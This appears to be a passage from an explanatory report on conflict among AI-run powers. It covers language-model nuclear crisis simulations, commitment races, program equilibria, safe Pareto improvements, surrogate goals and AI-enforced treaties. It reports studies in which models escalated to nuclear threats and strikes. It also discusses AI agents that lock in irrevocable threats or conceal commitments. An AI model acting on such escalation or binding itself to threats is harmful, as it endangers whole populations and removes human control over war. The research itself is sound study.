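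Secrecy may be the harder condition to meet. Factories large enough to overpower the rest of the world need a great deal of energy and give off heat, which mature sensors might detect even underground. Herd mentions surveillance by a group of cooperating AIs as one solution, with some loss of privacy. After the discussion, he concluded that a handful of superintelligences controlled by different governments could coexist for a time, but not indefinitely, unless they found ways to coordinate that humans had not thought of. He also came to expect that the first groups to control such an AI would attempt a pivotal act despite the danger. He hoped they would declare a global moratorium, share the benefits widely and use as little force as possible.

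Herd's essay makes a good case against letting the number of powers grow without limit. Its case that disaster follows when a few powers watch each other closely is much weaker, though those powers would still need an arrangement that worked for thousands of centuries.

### Crisis simulations with language models

Researchers have tried to learn how AI might behave in such a world by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues did this with five models that are now very old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Their actions ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but escalation was sometimes sudden and in rare cases ended in nuclear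 use.

In Payne's February 2026 study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

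| Model | Games with battlefield nuclear use or worse | Games with threats of all-out nuclear attack or worse | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Threats rarely made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action. Once nuclear weapons were in use, that fell to 18%. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when they were losing.

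GPT-5.2 escalated little and lost every game without a deadline, but it won 75% of the games with one and used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint did not anticipate the change. This fits the idea that a closing window of opportunity causes war, though Payne notes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

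The games also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and only that model knew it was a mistake. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. The frequency of accidents is not evidence about the real world, because Payne set it himself. But the two GPT-5.2 cases illustrate why a crisis is dangerous even if neither side intends to fight, since the same error does far less harm when tension is lower.

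Jensen and colleagues (2026) tested a larger set of models on single decisions. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country being advised and the wording, and gave every version to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models used nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and not on others. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

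Jensen's results probably differ from Payne's largely because of the setting. Payne's models played long games that ended with a winner, and their instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Jensen's models answered isolated questions with nothing to win. Language also matters. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A tendency that changes with language is a poor guide to what a model would do in a real crisis.

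These studies are evidence that relying on present models for military advice is dangerous, especially if a state asks once and acts on the answer. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligent powers. The models learned from human writing about war, had no stake in the outcome, and may have been continuing the kind of story the prompt suggested. Even *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses language models to test theories of international relations, does not aim to show that they behave as states or leaders do. A power that would really lose its cities or data centres might be far more careful.

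The simulations also left out most of the ways powers might avoid war. In a follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options and propose their own. In the arms-control scenarios, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Payne's models could announce anything but could not make binding commitments.

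## Threats and commitments that cannot be taken back

Rational powers sometimes go to war because they cannot bind themselves to a deal. AIs might be able to, for example by handing their weapons to a successor that can only follow the agreed terms. But the same ability would let them bind themselves to threats. If two powers do this at the same time, they can start a war that neither wanted and neither can call off.

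In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other has to swerve or die. Schelling's work on bargaining made this kind of move famous as an example of how giving up an option can be a source of strength. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* cites him for the point that credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone, but can also make threats more effective.

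Suppose the winner gets 5 and the driver who swerves gets 1. Both get 3 if both swerve, and a crash is worth −9 to each. A driver who keeps the wheel can still react to the other. If p is the chance that the other driver is throwing out a wheel at the same moment, throwing is worth

5(1 − p) − 9p = 5 − 14p

and keeping the wheel is worth

3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p

In a game of chicken, a driver does better to throw out the steering wheel whenever the chance that the other driver will do the same is below one in six. If both drivers put that chance at one in ten, both will throw out their wheels and both will die.

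### Commitment races

A commitment race is a contest to bind oneself to a demand before the other side does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences are bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they will give in to a credible threat however unfair it is. Such agents gain a great deal by committing first. An agent commits first, in this sense, if its rivals learn about its commitment before they have settled on their own. A commitment can therefore come first even if it is made later, because it already influences any rival that can accurately predict it.

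The race pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each modify themselves to punish bullies, but define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

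For example, A and B might divide 100 units of energy, of which A could use all and B could use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A holds out for 67 and B for 50, their demands add up to 117. Each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments bind both to fight.

Powers can also clash without disagreeing about fairness. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 30. War is therefore worth 20 to each, and the bargaining range runs from 20 to 80. If B locks in a demand for 70 and A has made no commitment, A will accept the remaining 30. To prevent this, A might lock in a demand for 50. If B sees A's commitment in time, B will settle for 50 too. If B has already locked in its demand for 70, they will fight.

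Let s be the chance that B sees A's commitment in time. Committing is worth 20 + 30s to A, which is more than the 30 it gets by not committing if s is above a third. B chooses between a safe 50 and a gamble on 70. If B thinks there is a chance p that A has already committed without B knowing, the gamble is worth 70 − 50p, which is more than 50 if p is below 40%. So if A thinks s is 50% and B thinks p is 30%, both lock in their demands, which add up to 120, and the powers go to war.

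A and B know each other's strength and costs, and the balance between them is not changing, but neither knows what the other has just done. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes a similar case, in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. As a safeguard, each AI could include a clause that cancels its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a rival that reads the clause can demand as much as it likes and wait for the cancellation, so each AI has a reason to leave the clause out.

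These commitments could also make wars harder to end, because a power that cannot take back its commitment to fight cannot surrender when it is losing. A larger share of such wars might therefore be irrecoverable.

### Agents that read each other's code

The same ability to make binding commitments can produce cooperation where ordinary rational agents would fail to cooperate. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a computer program to act for them, where each program can read the other's text. In a program equilibrium, no player can do better by switching programs.

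In the prisoner's dilemma of the AI race, where each side gets 3 if both hold back but 2 if both race, ordinary players end up racing. Now suppose each side submits the following program:

1. Read your own text and the text of the other program.
2. Compare them character by character.
3. If they are identical, hold back.
4. Otherwise, race.

If both sides submit it, the texts match and each side gets a payoff of 3. A side that submits anything else faces a rival that races, so it can get at most 2. Neither side has a reason to switch, even though they play only once and nobody punishes them afterwards.

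This program is fragile, because an extra space in one copy would be enough to start the race. FairBot instead looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies programs that run their opponents, so that two programs that behave the same way receive the same treatment. Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever, but a small random element can prevent this. If each program holds back without looking 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its choice, the chain of simulations ends after about a hundred steps on average, and both programs hold back.

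Tennenholtz also proves that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against rivals trying to hold it down. This makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, but it helps less with bargaining. In the dispute over a prize worth 100, any division that gives A between 20 and 80 can be a program equilibrium. A might submit "if your program is the same as mine, split 55–45, otherwise fight", while B submits a program that differs only in specifying a 45–55 split. Each program would be in equilibrium with a copy of itself, but because these two differ, the result is war.

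Smarter programs do not remove this danger. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. Each side gets 3 at its own favourite time and 1 at the other's. The third time gives both 1, and failing to meet gives both 0. Each side expects the other's program to insist on its own favourite time but give way to a program that never yields. The best reply is therefore a program that never yields, so both sides submit one and no meeting takes place.

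Code that other agents can read may help them verify cooperative commitments, but it may also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, as Macé and colleagues note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*.

### DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining

Tennenholtz's players choose their programs once, at the same time, whereas real powers could make commitments gradually while watching each other. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides the interaction between two agents, Alice and Bob, into two phases, separated by T, the first moment when each knows which single program the other has adopted.

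Before T, each agent can make partial commitments that narrow its later choices. Alice might commit never to accept less than 50%, or leave her remaining decisions to a successor trained to reason in a particular way. She can spend the time thinking or building better ways to commit. She can also open or close the channels through which she learns what Bob has committed to. Closing them may help if she cannot yet bind herself to the program she wants, because Bob gains little from locking in a high demand if he knows she will not see it. But this is risky, because Bob may be doing the same.

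After T, the programs bargain by reporting their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If Alice has locked in 50% and Bob 70%, each carries out its fallback, which may be war. Both can now read the other's program perfectly, but neither can change its own in response.

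The model does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies, which requires the players to guess correctly what the others will do. Nothing before T guarantees that they will. People who play the same game many times can learn from their mistakes, but a power that binds itself irrevocably may have only one chance.

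Estimates of risk depend heavily on what each side believes about the other. In Chicken, suppose each driver throws out the wheel with a probability of one in six, and each knows this about the other. Neither then has a reason to change, and they crash in one encounter out of 36. If the payoff from a crash were −999 instead of −9, the equilibrium probability of throwing out the wheel would fall to about 0.2%, and they would crash only about four times in a million. This suggests that terrible weapons make commitment races safe as long as each side's beliefs about the other are correct. If each driver is wrongly certain that the other will hold on to the wheel, they will crash every time, however terrible the crash. DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* therefore recommends asking what agents might believe about each other, and what would follow from those beliefs.

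The model simplifies by assuming that every commitment is fully credible, that neither agent has private information, and that only two agents interact at a time. With more powers watching, an agent might benefit from a reputation for making reasonable demands, but it might also benefit from a reputation for never backing down.

### Keeping the demands but not the war

Powers that cannot agree on a division may still agree on a less destructive way to handle the dispute. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. It is "safe" because nobody has to predict how the original bargaining would have gone.

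DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents bargaining over the values of a future superintelligence. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each then adds a clause to its program that commits it to try to take over without using a doomsday device if the talks fail and the other agent has the same clause. The demands don't change and the agents still clash, but the world survives. They don't have to agree on what is fair, and neither gives up any bargaining power.

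The parties could replace the war with a simulation of it, or with a lottery weighted by each side's odds of victory, as in Powell's argument about indivisible prizes. In the dispute over a prize worth 100, the lottery is worth 50 to each power.

However, a milder fallback gives each side a reason to demand more. With war as the fallback, B would demand 70 only if it thought the chance that A had committed was below 40%. With a lottery worth 50 as the fallback, B has nothing to lose by demanding 70. Each side therefore has to bargain as if failing to agree would still mean war.

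*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how an agreement can preserve the original incentives exactly. It uses the Chicken payoffs given earlier, but lets one driver make a humiliating concession that gives the other driver 8 and the conceding driver 0. Nobody would concede without an agreement, because swerving always gives that driver more. But the concession produces a larger total than any other outcome, so drivers who can make binding agreements and pay each other can use it to make both better off. Each driver secretly writes "dare" or "swerve", and the agreement specifies what happens for each pair of answers.

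| Answers | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5. Because all the payoffs move by the same rule, a driver should still dare exactly when the chance of the other daring is below one in six. If both dare, a random draw gives a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve. A driver who expected to win and a driver who expected to lose can both accept the agreement without settling who was right.

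Such agreements, called safe Pareto improvements, exist for many more games if the players can pay each other or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that, with outsiders involved, one exists for essentially any game in which the players' payoffs do not always add up to the same total. War meets this condition because it destroys things, which lowers the total. In their tests on randomly generated games, payments and outside contracts made safe Pareto improvements more common and more valuable than earlier methods did, and payments between players helped most. But the players must be able to bind themselves jointly, and an outsider willing to insure two superintelligent powers might be hard to find.

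### Surrogate goals

A power can also redirect threats by changing what it cares about. It adds an otherwise meaningless goal in the hope that threats will target this goal instead of anything that matters. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann (2017) called it "surrogate goals" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

Suppose B regularly extorts concessions from A by threatening to destroy one of its cities. A builds a successor AI that hates the thought of a particular lunar crater being painted blue slightly more than it hates losing a city. B can now threaten to paint the crater, which takes fewer resources than bombing a city and is just as likely to make A give in. If A refuses three of ten threats and B always follows through, the result is three blue craters instead of three ruined cities. B gets the same concessions as before, so it has no reason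 to object. Because the successor hates the blue crater slightly more than losing a city, B has a reason to switch threats even if it has some doubt about whether A really cares about craters.

The most delicate part is getting the successor to give in to crater threats about as readily as to threats against cities. If it gives in less readily, B may go back to threatening cities, and if it gives in much more readily, A has made itself easier to extort. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, identifies private information as a main obstacle, since the two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is to the other. DiGiovanni thinks that surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already knows it will lose only a crater might make much bolder demands.

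### Why a power might refuse a safer fallback

A party may not want to adopt an arrangement even if it would benefit everyone once all had adopted it. DiGiovanni and colleagues analyse this problem using programs that can renegotiate. Such a program first checks whether the other can renegotiate too. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result would be a wasteful conflict and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry out that improvement. Otherwise, they follow their original plans.

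DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by using a program that is willing to renegotiate, as long as it is certain that nobody will punish it for that willingness. The programs still have to propose the same improvement, which could recreate the original bargaining problem. The researchers partly solve this by letting each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and choosing an outcome that is in both sets. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, each player is then sure of at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient agreement. If 50–50 and 30–70 are the only efficient settlements in the dispute between A and B, A is sure of at least 30 and B of at least 50. Both amounts are much better than the 20 each would get from war, but they add up to only 80, so a fifth of the prize could still be wasted.

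The guarantee has a weakness, because if B is sure of 50 whatever happens, it loses nothing by holding out for 70. DiGiovanni now thinks the procedure needs to change, since its offer is open to anyone willing to negotiate this way, including players who respond by bargaining harder. He expects restricting the offer to fix this but has not yet confirmed it formally.

The assumption that nobody punishes a willingness to renegotiate is also open to doubt. Instead of examining a power's program in detail, a rival might use a crude rule, such as demanding more from anyone known to accept safer fallbacks. A power that expects this would do better to look stubborn. The proofs also assume that the players choose their programs independently, although DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption.

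Verification may be the hardest requirement for rival powers, because each has to check both what the other will do and what it would have done in other circumstances. Suppose B demands 60% whether or not A accepts the safer fallback, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that A would refuse. It is unclear whether A should regard B as taking advantage of it. Researchers disagree about which of these comparisons matters, and both are much harder to check than the number of missiles a rival has.

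Oesterheld has raised the deeper objection that an arrangement may improve on the parties' default way of bargaining, but this does not show that it is better than every other strategy they could adopt. A power that is free to change its approach needs a reason to choose the safe improvement over a more selfish strategy.

Careless decisions could also rule out these arrangements before anyone considers them. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

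### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to test whether today's models can use such commitments. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models played games such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma by writing Python programs that received the opponent's code before choosing a move. These programs inspected the opponent's code and adapted to it. Groups of models that started with cooperative, deceptive or payoff-maximising aims settled into approximate program equilibria. On a separate test of reasoning about this kind of code, the best models scored above 85%.

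A score of 85% is impressive but would be a poor basis for disarming, because two powers that each read the other correctly 85% of the time would both be right only about 72% of the time if their errors were independent. Newer models are probably better at this, but they will also write more complicated programs for each other to read. Proving exactly what an arbitrary program will do is often impractical, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's strategies.

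Contracts avoid some of this difficulty because the agents have to understand only the agreement, not each other's minds. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), self-interested models bargained over contracts that ranged from formal specifications to ordinary language. Models of different sizes all performed poorly when the parties' situations were asymmetric. Rival powers will rarely be in identical situations, and in the energy example above, two fairness rules disagreed just because one side could use twice as much energy as the other.

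*CoopEval* (2026) tests several ways of sustaining cooperation between models, including repeated play, mediators and contracts. In the mediator and contract tests, each model makes a proposal, then votes for every proposal it would accept. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. The vote prevents a race to impose proposals, but it works because the experiment requires every model to follow the procedure. Rival powers would have to agree on a procedure themselves.

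DiGiovanni reports that models have so far been mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. This is an informal observation, but it is relevant because AIs much like these might make the first binding commitments.

### Whether superintelligent powers would avoid the race

A superintelligent agent would know that hasty commitments can lead to disaster and could resolve to think carefully first. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an online essay, argues that there is no real time pressure. An agent that refuses to look at or simulate its rival until it has made its own commitment cannot be bullied by commitments it has not seen, so it can take as long as it likes. Each side would then demand roughly what it expected the other to leave it.

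The essay also suggests commitments that limit the losses from small mismatches. Suppose both sides claim 51% of a pie, and each has promised to destroy whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's loss triggers further, smaller penalties until both end up with 47%. An error of one point on each side destroys six points in total but does not lead to war.

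Within days, the essay's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could gain by making an exception for rivals that had bound themselves before they could have known about the exception. It would lose nothing by giving in to these rivals, since its policy could not have influenced them. But if enough agents reason this way, crude early ultimatums work again, and agents again have reason to race to commit first.

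Kokotajlo replies to the optimists that foresight helps agents see disaster coming, but also lets them see that rivals are studying them and will adapt to whatever they commit to. Each therefore has an incentive to commit sooner than it would like, while it knows less. In the 50–70 example, A commits if it thinks the chance that B will notice in time is above a third. The more perceptive B is, the higher that chance, and the more attractive early commitment becomes for A.

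If B can see A's commitment, it will settle for 50 and there will be no war, so this does not quite show that foresight makes war more likely. The danger is that each side commits because it expects the other to see its commitment and settle. Two powers could both be wrong about this even if they were very good at predicting each other, though not if their predictions were perfect.

Another way to discourage extortion is to give in only some of the time. If A accepts a demand for 70 with a probability of 60% and otherwise fights, B can expect 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50, which is no better than asking for half, so a rational B that knows A's policy has no reason to demand more. But if B locked in its demand before learning the policy, there is still a 40% chance of war. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues more generally that a conflict all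 parties regret may have seemed worth risking beforehand. It adds that agents that agree they should cooperate may still insist on different ways of doing so.

Mature superintelligences would probably avoid the crudest races to commit first, and graduated penalties and occasional concessions would reduce the damage from the rest. There is much less reason to expect the same of the first AIs able to bind themselves, or of the governments instructing them. Wiser successors might recognize that these early commitments were mistakes but be unable to undo them.

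### Whether the danger passes

Unlike false alarms, commitment races do not have to recur every century, because they end once all the powers have made compatible commitments that nobody can change. The risk would then be more like a single gamble at the start. If each of the 45 pairs among ten powers independently had the one-in-36 chance of a crash from the Chicken example, there would be only a 28% chance that every pair avoided one.

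Leskelä expects something like this early unstable period. The first advanced AIs might be too opaque to make convincing commitments, and their successors might redesign themselves to be easier to verify. In the meantime, the powers could jointly build an arbitrator, a far more capable system that checks whether agents intend to keep their promises. It would be expensive, but they might need it only until they had made most of the valuable agreements.

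However, the result of this gamble could take a long time to appear. Kokotajlo's two AIs made their commitments years before they met. A promise to fight over some future provocation has no visible effect until the provocation occurs, so centuries of peace would be weak evidence that the powers' commitments were compatible, even though survival normally shows that the risk is low.

New races could also start. Commitments about territory might not cover an energy source discovered later, and old disputes would reopen when temporary commitments expired. A new power that could see the existing powers' commitments would be less of a problem, because it would have to adapt to them. But one that had developed in secret might arrive with binding demands of its own.

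Commitments that covered every future dispute could end the races permanently, but the powers would have to make them early, when they knew least about each other and about what they would later want to divide. Narrower commitments would let the powers keep learning, but they would race again each time a new dispute arose. If the powers wrote their commitments together as a treaty, they would still face this choice, but none of them would have to guess what the others were committing to.

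## How treaties enforced by AI would work

Powers that sign a treaty would each need a reason to believe that the others would comply. Companies that sign a contract have one, because a court will punish whichever of them breaks it. Rival powers have no court with an army to enforce its rulings. Some writers on AI think that AI systems could enforce a treaty instead, and that this could bring the risk of war close to zero for as long as the treaty lasted.

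### The argument for an AI enforcer

*Freeing Thucydides*, an online essay that credits its central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, sets out the argument most directly. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", in which a declining power attacks a rising one while it still can. The argument has three steps:

1. Rivals nearly always prefer some deal to a war, but mistrust and secrecy can keep them from reaching it.
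2. An enforcer could remove both obstacles if it could catch and punish cheats, and check secret information without passing it on.
3. AI could be that enforcer, because its builders might be able to guarantee that it will follow fixed rules indefinitely.

The claim about bargaining comes from Fearon and Powell. Building an enforcer also has precedents. The American states handed control of armed force to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up parts of their sovereignty in return for rules that bind them all. Rival great powers have never done anything similar, partly because no human institution could reassure them enough. The commander of a world army might favour his own country or take a bribe, and he would eventually retire and be replaced by someone with different views.

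Most of the doubt concerns the guarantee in the last step. According to *Freeing Thucydides*, the AIs must be able to construct a deal, and humans must trust them. A government could forbid its AIs to bargain, but its leaders could still bargain themselves or use other AIs, unless the country had already bound itself irrevocably against making deals. Mutual spite could also rule out a deal, though the essay treats this as a contrived case. Verification is a harder problem. An inspector who can read an AI's weights, the numbers that define it, still cannot tell from them how it will behave, and every device for checking an AI needs checking itself. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that the powers need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. Human states, which cannot read each other's minds, have kept some treaties for decades.

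By then, governments will probably have handed much of their economies and armed forces to AI. The system explaining to a president why the deal is better than a war would be the one the president already relies on to run the air force. Leaders would plausibly trust its advice, but the treaty can be no more trustworthy than the AIs that negotiate it.

The powers might begin with a narrow agreement and extend it once they find that it works. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that this process would be fast and would end with the powers giving up their weapons for good, because each would prefer a permanent settlement to a balance that someone might later upset. The AIs might not need to be superintelligent. "A billion saintly human-level AIs might suffice" if the alternative were bad enough.

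In a comment reproduced in *Duration of the time of perils*, Carl Shulman suggests that the same AI police systems could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He expects the world to move between arrangements until it reaches a stable one. The earlier worked example gave settlements a 0.1% chance of lapsing per century, and his claim implies that this chance could be practically zero. However, the powers would first have to want to sign such a treaty.

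### Why uncertain rivals would sign

Fin Moorhouse (2026), in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, argues that great powers could lock in agreements while they are still unsure which of them will come out ahead, much as people buy house insurance before lightning strikes.

Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

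Moorhouse assumes that both care about the order of magnitude of their resources. In economists' terms they have logarithmic utility, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Using logarithms to base 10, the gamble is worth

½ × log 10,000 + ½ × log 1 = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 = log 100

The gamble is therefore only as good as having 100 units for certain. The equal split gives each power fifty times as much.

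With other odds, a power whose chance of winning is p values the gamble at 10,000^p units. The amount left over to share then depends on how uncertain the contest is:

| Stronger power's chance of winning | Gamble's worth to the stronger power | Gamble's worth to the weaker power | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | about 6,020 |
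| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | about 880 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | none |

Some deal is better for both powers as long as there is any doubt about the winner, and both prefer an equal split unless one side's chance of winning is above about 92%. The gain shrinks as the doubt disappears, and if the powers knew who was going to win, the winner would have no reason to share. Moorhouse concludes that both do better in expectation by signing early.

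In this example, a deal is also possible even when both sides are very overconfident. If each were 90% sure of winning, each would still accept any share above 3,981 units, and these minimums total less than 8,000. Their estimated chances of winning could add up to about 185% before a deal became impossible, compared with 120% in the earlier example of war over a prize worth 100.

Most of this depends on logarithmic utility. A power that valued every unit equally would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the equal split. It would sign only to avoid losses from the contest, which Moorhouse's example leaves out. Governments whose citizens are already rich are probably more like Moorhouse's powers, but an AI that wanted to turn as much matter as possible into something it liked might be more like the power that values every unit equally.

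The same caution that leads a power to sign a treaty also makes it less willing to cheat. Suppose one side could try to break out of the equal split, and would end up with 10,000 units if it succeeded and 1 if it failed. With logarithmic utility, it would try only if its chance of success were above about 92%. If it valued every unit equally, a chance of about 50% would be enough. Enforcement can therefore deter cheating without making it impossible, by keeping the chance of success below the relevant threshold.

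Enforcing treaties with AI is still difficult. Moorhouse shares Patell and Guest's worry that penalties would do little to deter a power that is about to dominate everyone else. A power could also comply for years while secretly preparing to break the treaty once its odds of success were good enough.

### Five ways to hold a power to its word

Moorhouse considers five ways of enforcing such a deal and expects that the powers would combine them. In the most familiar, balanced growth with retaliation, the powers agree to grow in proportion, watch each other, and answer small breaches with small punishments. If a power would gain 50 units once by cheating and then lose 10 units to retaliation every year afterward, cheating is worthwhile only if it values each year less than five-sixths as much as the year before. Patience helps sustain the deal because no single move can end the contest, whereas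 in Powell's model patience made war more likely.

For the threat of retaliation to hold a treaty together, each side must be able to see the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear arsenals relied on satellites, and later on inspections, to meet the first condition. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped with the second by limiting defences, so that neither side could attack without exposing itself to retaliation. Moorhouse regards mutual sabotage of the kind that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose as another version of this idea. He sees a weakness in it, because a power might be able to build the technology for a breakout in secret, and retaliation does not prevent a breach that nobody notices until it has succeeded.

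The powers could also negotiate in stages, which would protect each of them from a long commitment to a bad bargain that it does not yet understand. An initial treaty might cover only the resources they could use within twenty years, with a promise to discuss the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, and Moorhouse thinks this may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth.

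But the terms of each renewal will reflect the balance of power at the time. If the weaker side's chance of winning a war had fallen to 1%, and the two sides agreed on the midpoint between the least each would accept, the weaker side would get about 440 units instead of 5,000. Both sides might therefore race to be stronger when the treaty expired, and the race could destroy the treaty early. Each renewal could also fail. If the powers renewed every twenty years and each renewal had a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of a lapse would be about 0.5% per century, five times the figure in the earlier worked example.

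With self-commitment devices, each power binds itself. It might put an AI in charge of retaliation and instruct it to respond even when responding no longer helps. Moorhouse compares this to the Soviet "dead hand", but an AI could match its response to the size of the breach. A power could also build a system that harms the power itself if it breaks the treaty. In the example, a device that destroyed 6,000 of its owner's units would leave a successful cheat with 4,000, less than the 5,000 it would have by complying. This resembles the deposit that Patell and Guest suggest a leading power could post, except that the power keeps it at home.

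Moorhouse worries that the other side cannot easily confirm what the device really does. A government could build a convincing device that never goes off, or one with a hidden switch. Inspectors would have to understand an unfamiliar AI designed by the power they are inspecting, which may be harder than counting missiles.

The United States and China could also jointly build an impartial military strong enough to deter cheating, and give command of it to AI systems that must follow the treaty. Earlier proposals for a world police force had the problem that political rivals would want to capture the force more than anything else. Moorhouse thinks this might matter much less for an AI force, since the powers would design its motives together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to check.

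How strong an enforcement force must be depends on who fights beside it. Suppose that each of two powers has 100 units of strength. A force that had to defeat either one alone would need more than 100. If the victim of a breach joined in, a force of 30 would be enough, because together they would have 130 against the cheat's 100. The smaller force is also less tempting to capture. A power that seized it would have 130 against its rival's 100, compared with 250 if it seized a force of 150. But a force of 30 leaves little margin if one power has secretly grown. With three equal powers, it could not stop two of them from attacking the third.

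Finally, the powers could merge by centralising functions that they both perform, so that each came to rely on the other. The early members of what became the European Union did this with trade policy and competition rules, and later most of them shared a currency, partly to make another war unthinkable. Moorhouse mentions a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly instead of racing for it. He names no specific weakness in merging, but one possible weakness is that a power that could rebuild a shared function in a month would depend on the arrangement much less than a partner that needed ten years.

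Moorhouse is unsure whether these mechanisms would hold, though he is more hopeful than not. They would be new and largely untested when the powers needed them, and the people in charge might find them too strange to rely on. He adds that if a deal is attractive enough, both sides can accept some chance that it will fail.

### Agents that refuse to break the treaty

A different approach is to build treaty compliance into the AI systems that governments already use. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, defines a treaty-following agent as one that generally obeys its principals loyally but refuses to do anything that would breach a particular treaty. The treaty text that guides such agents is called an "AI-guiding treaty".

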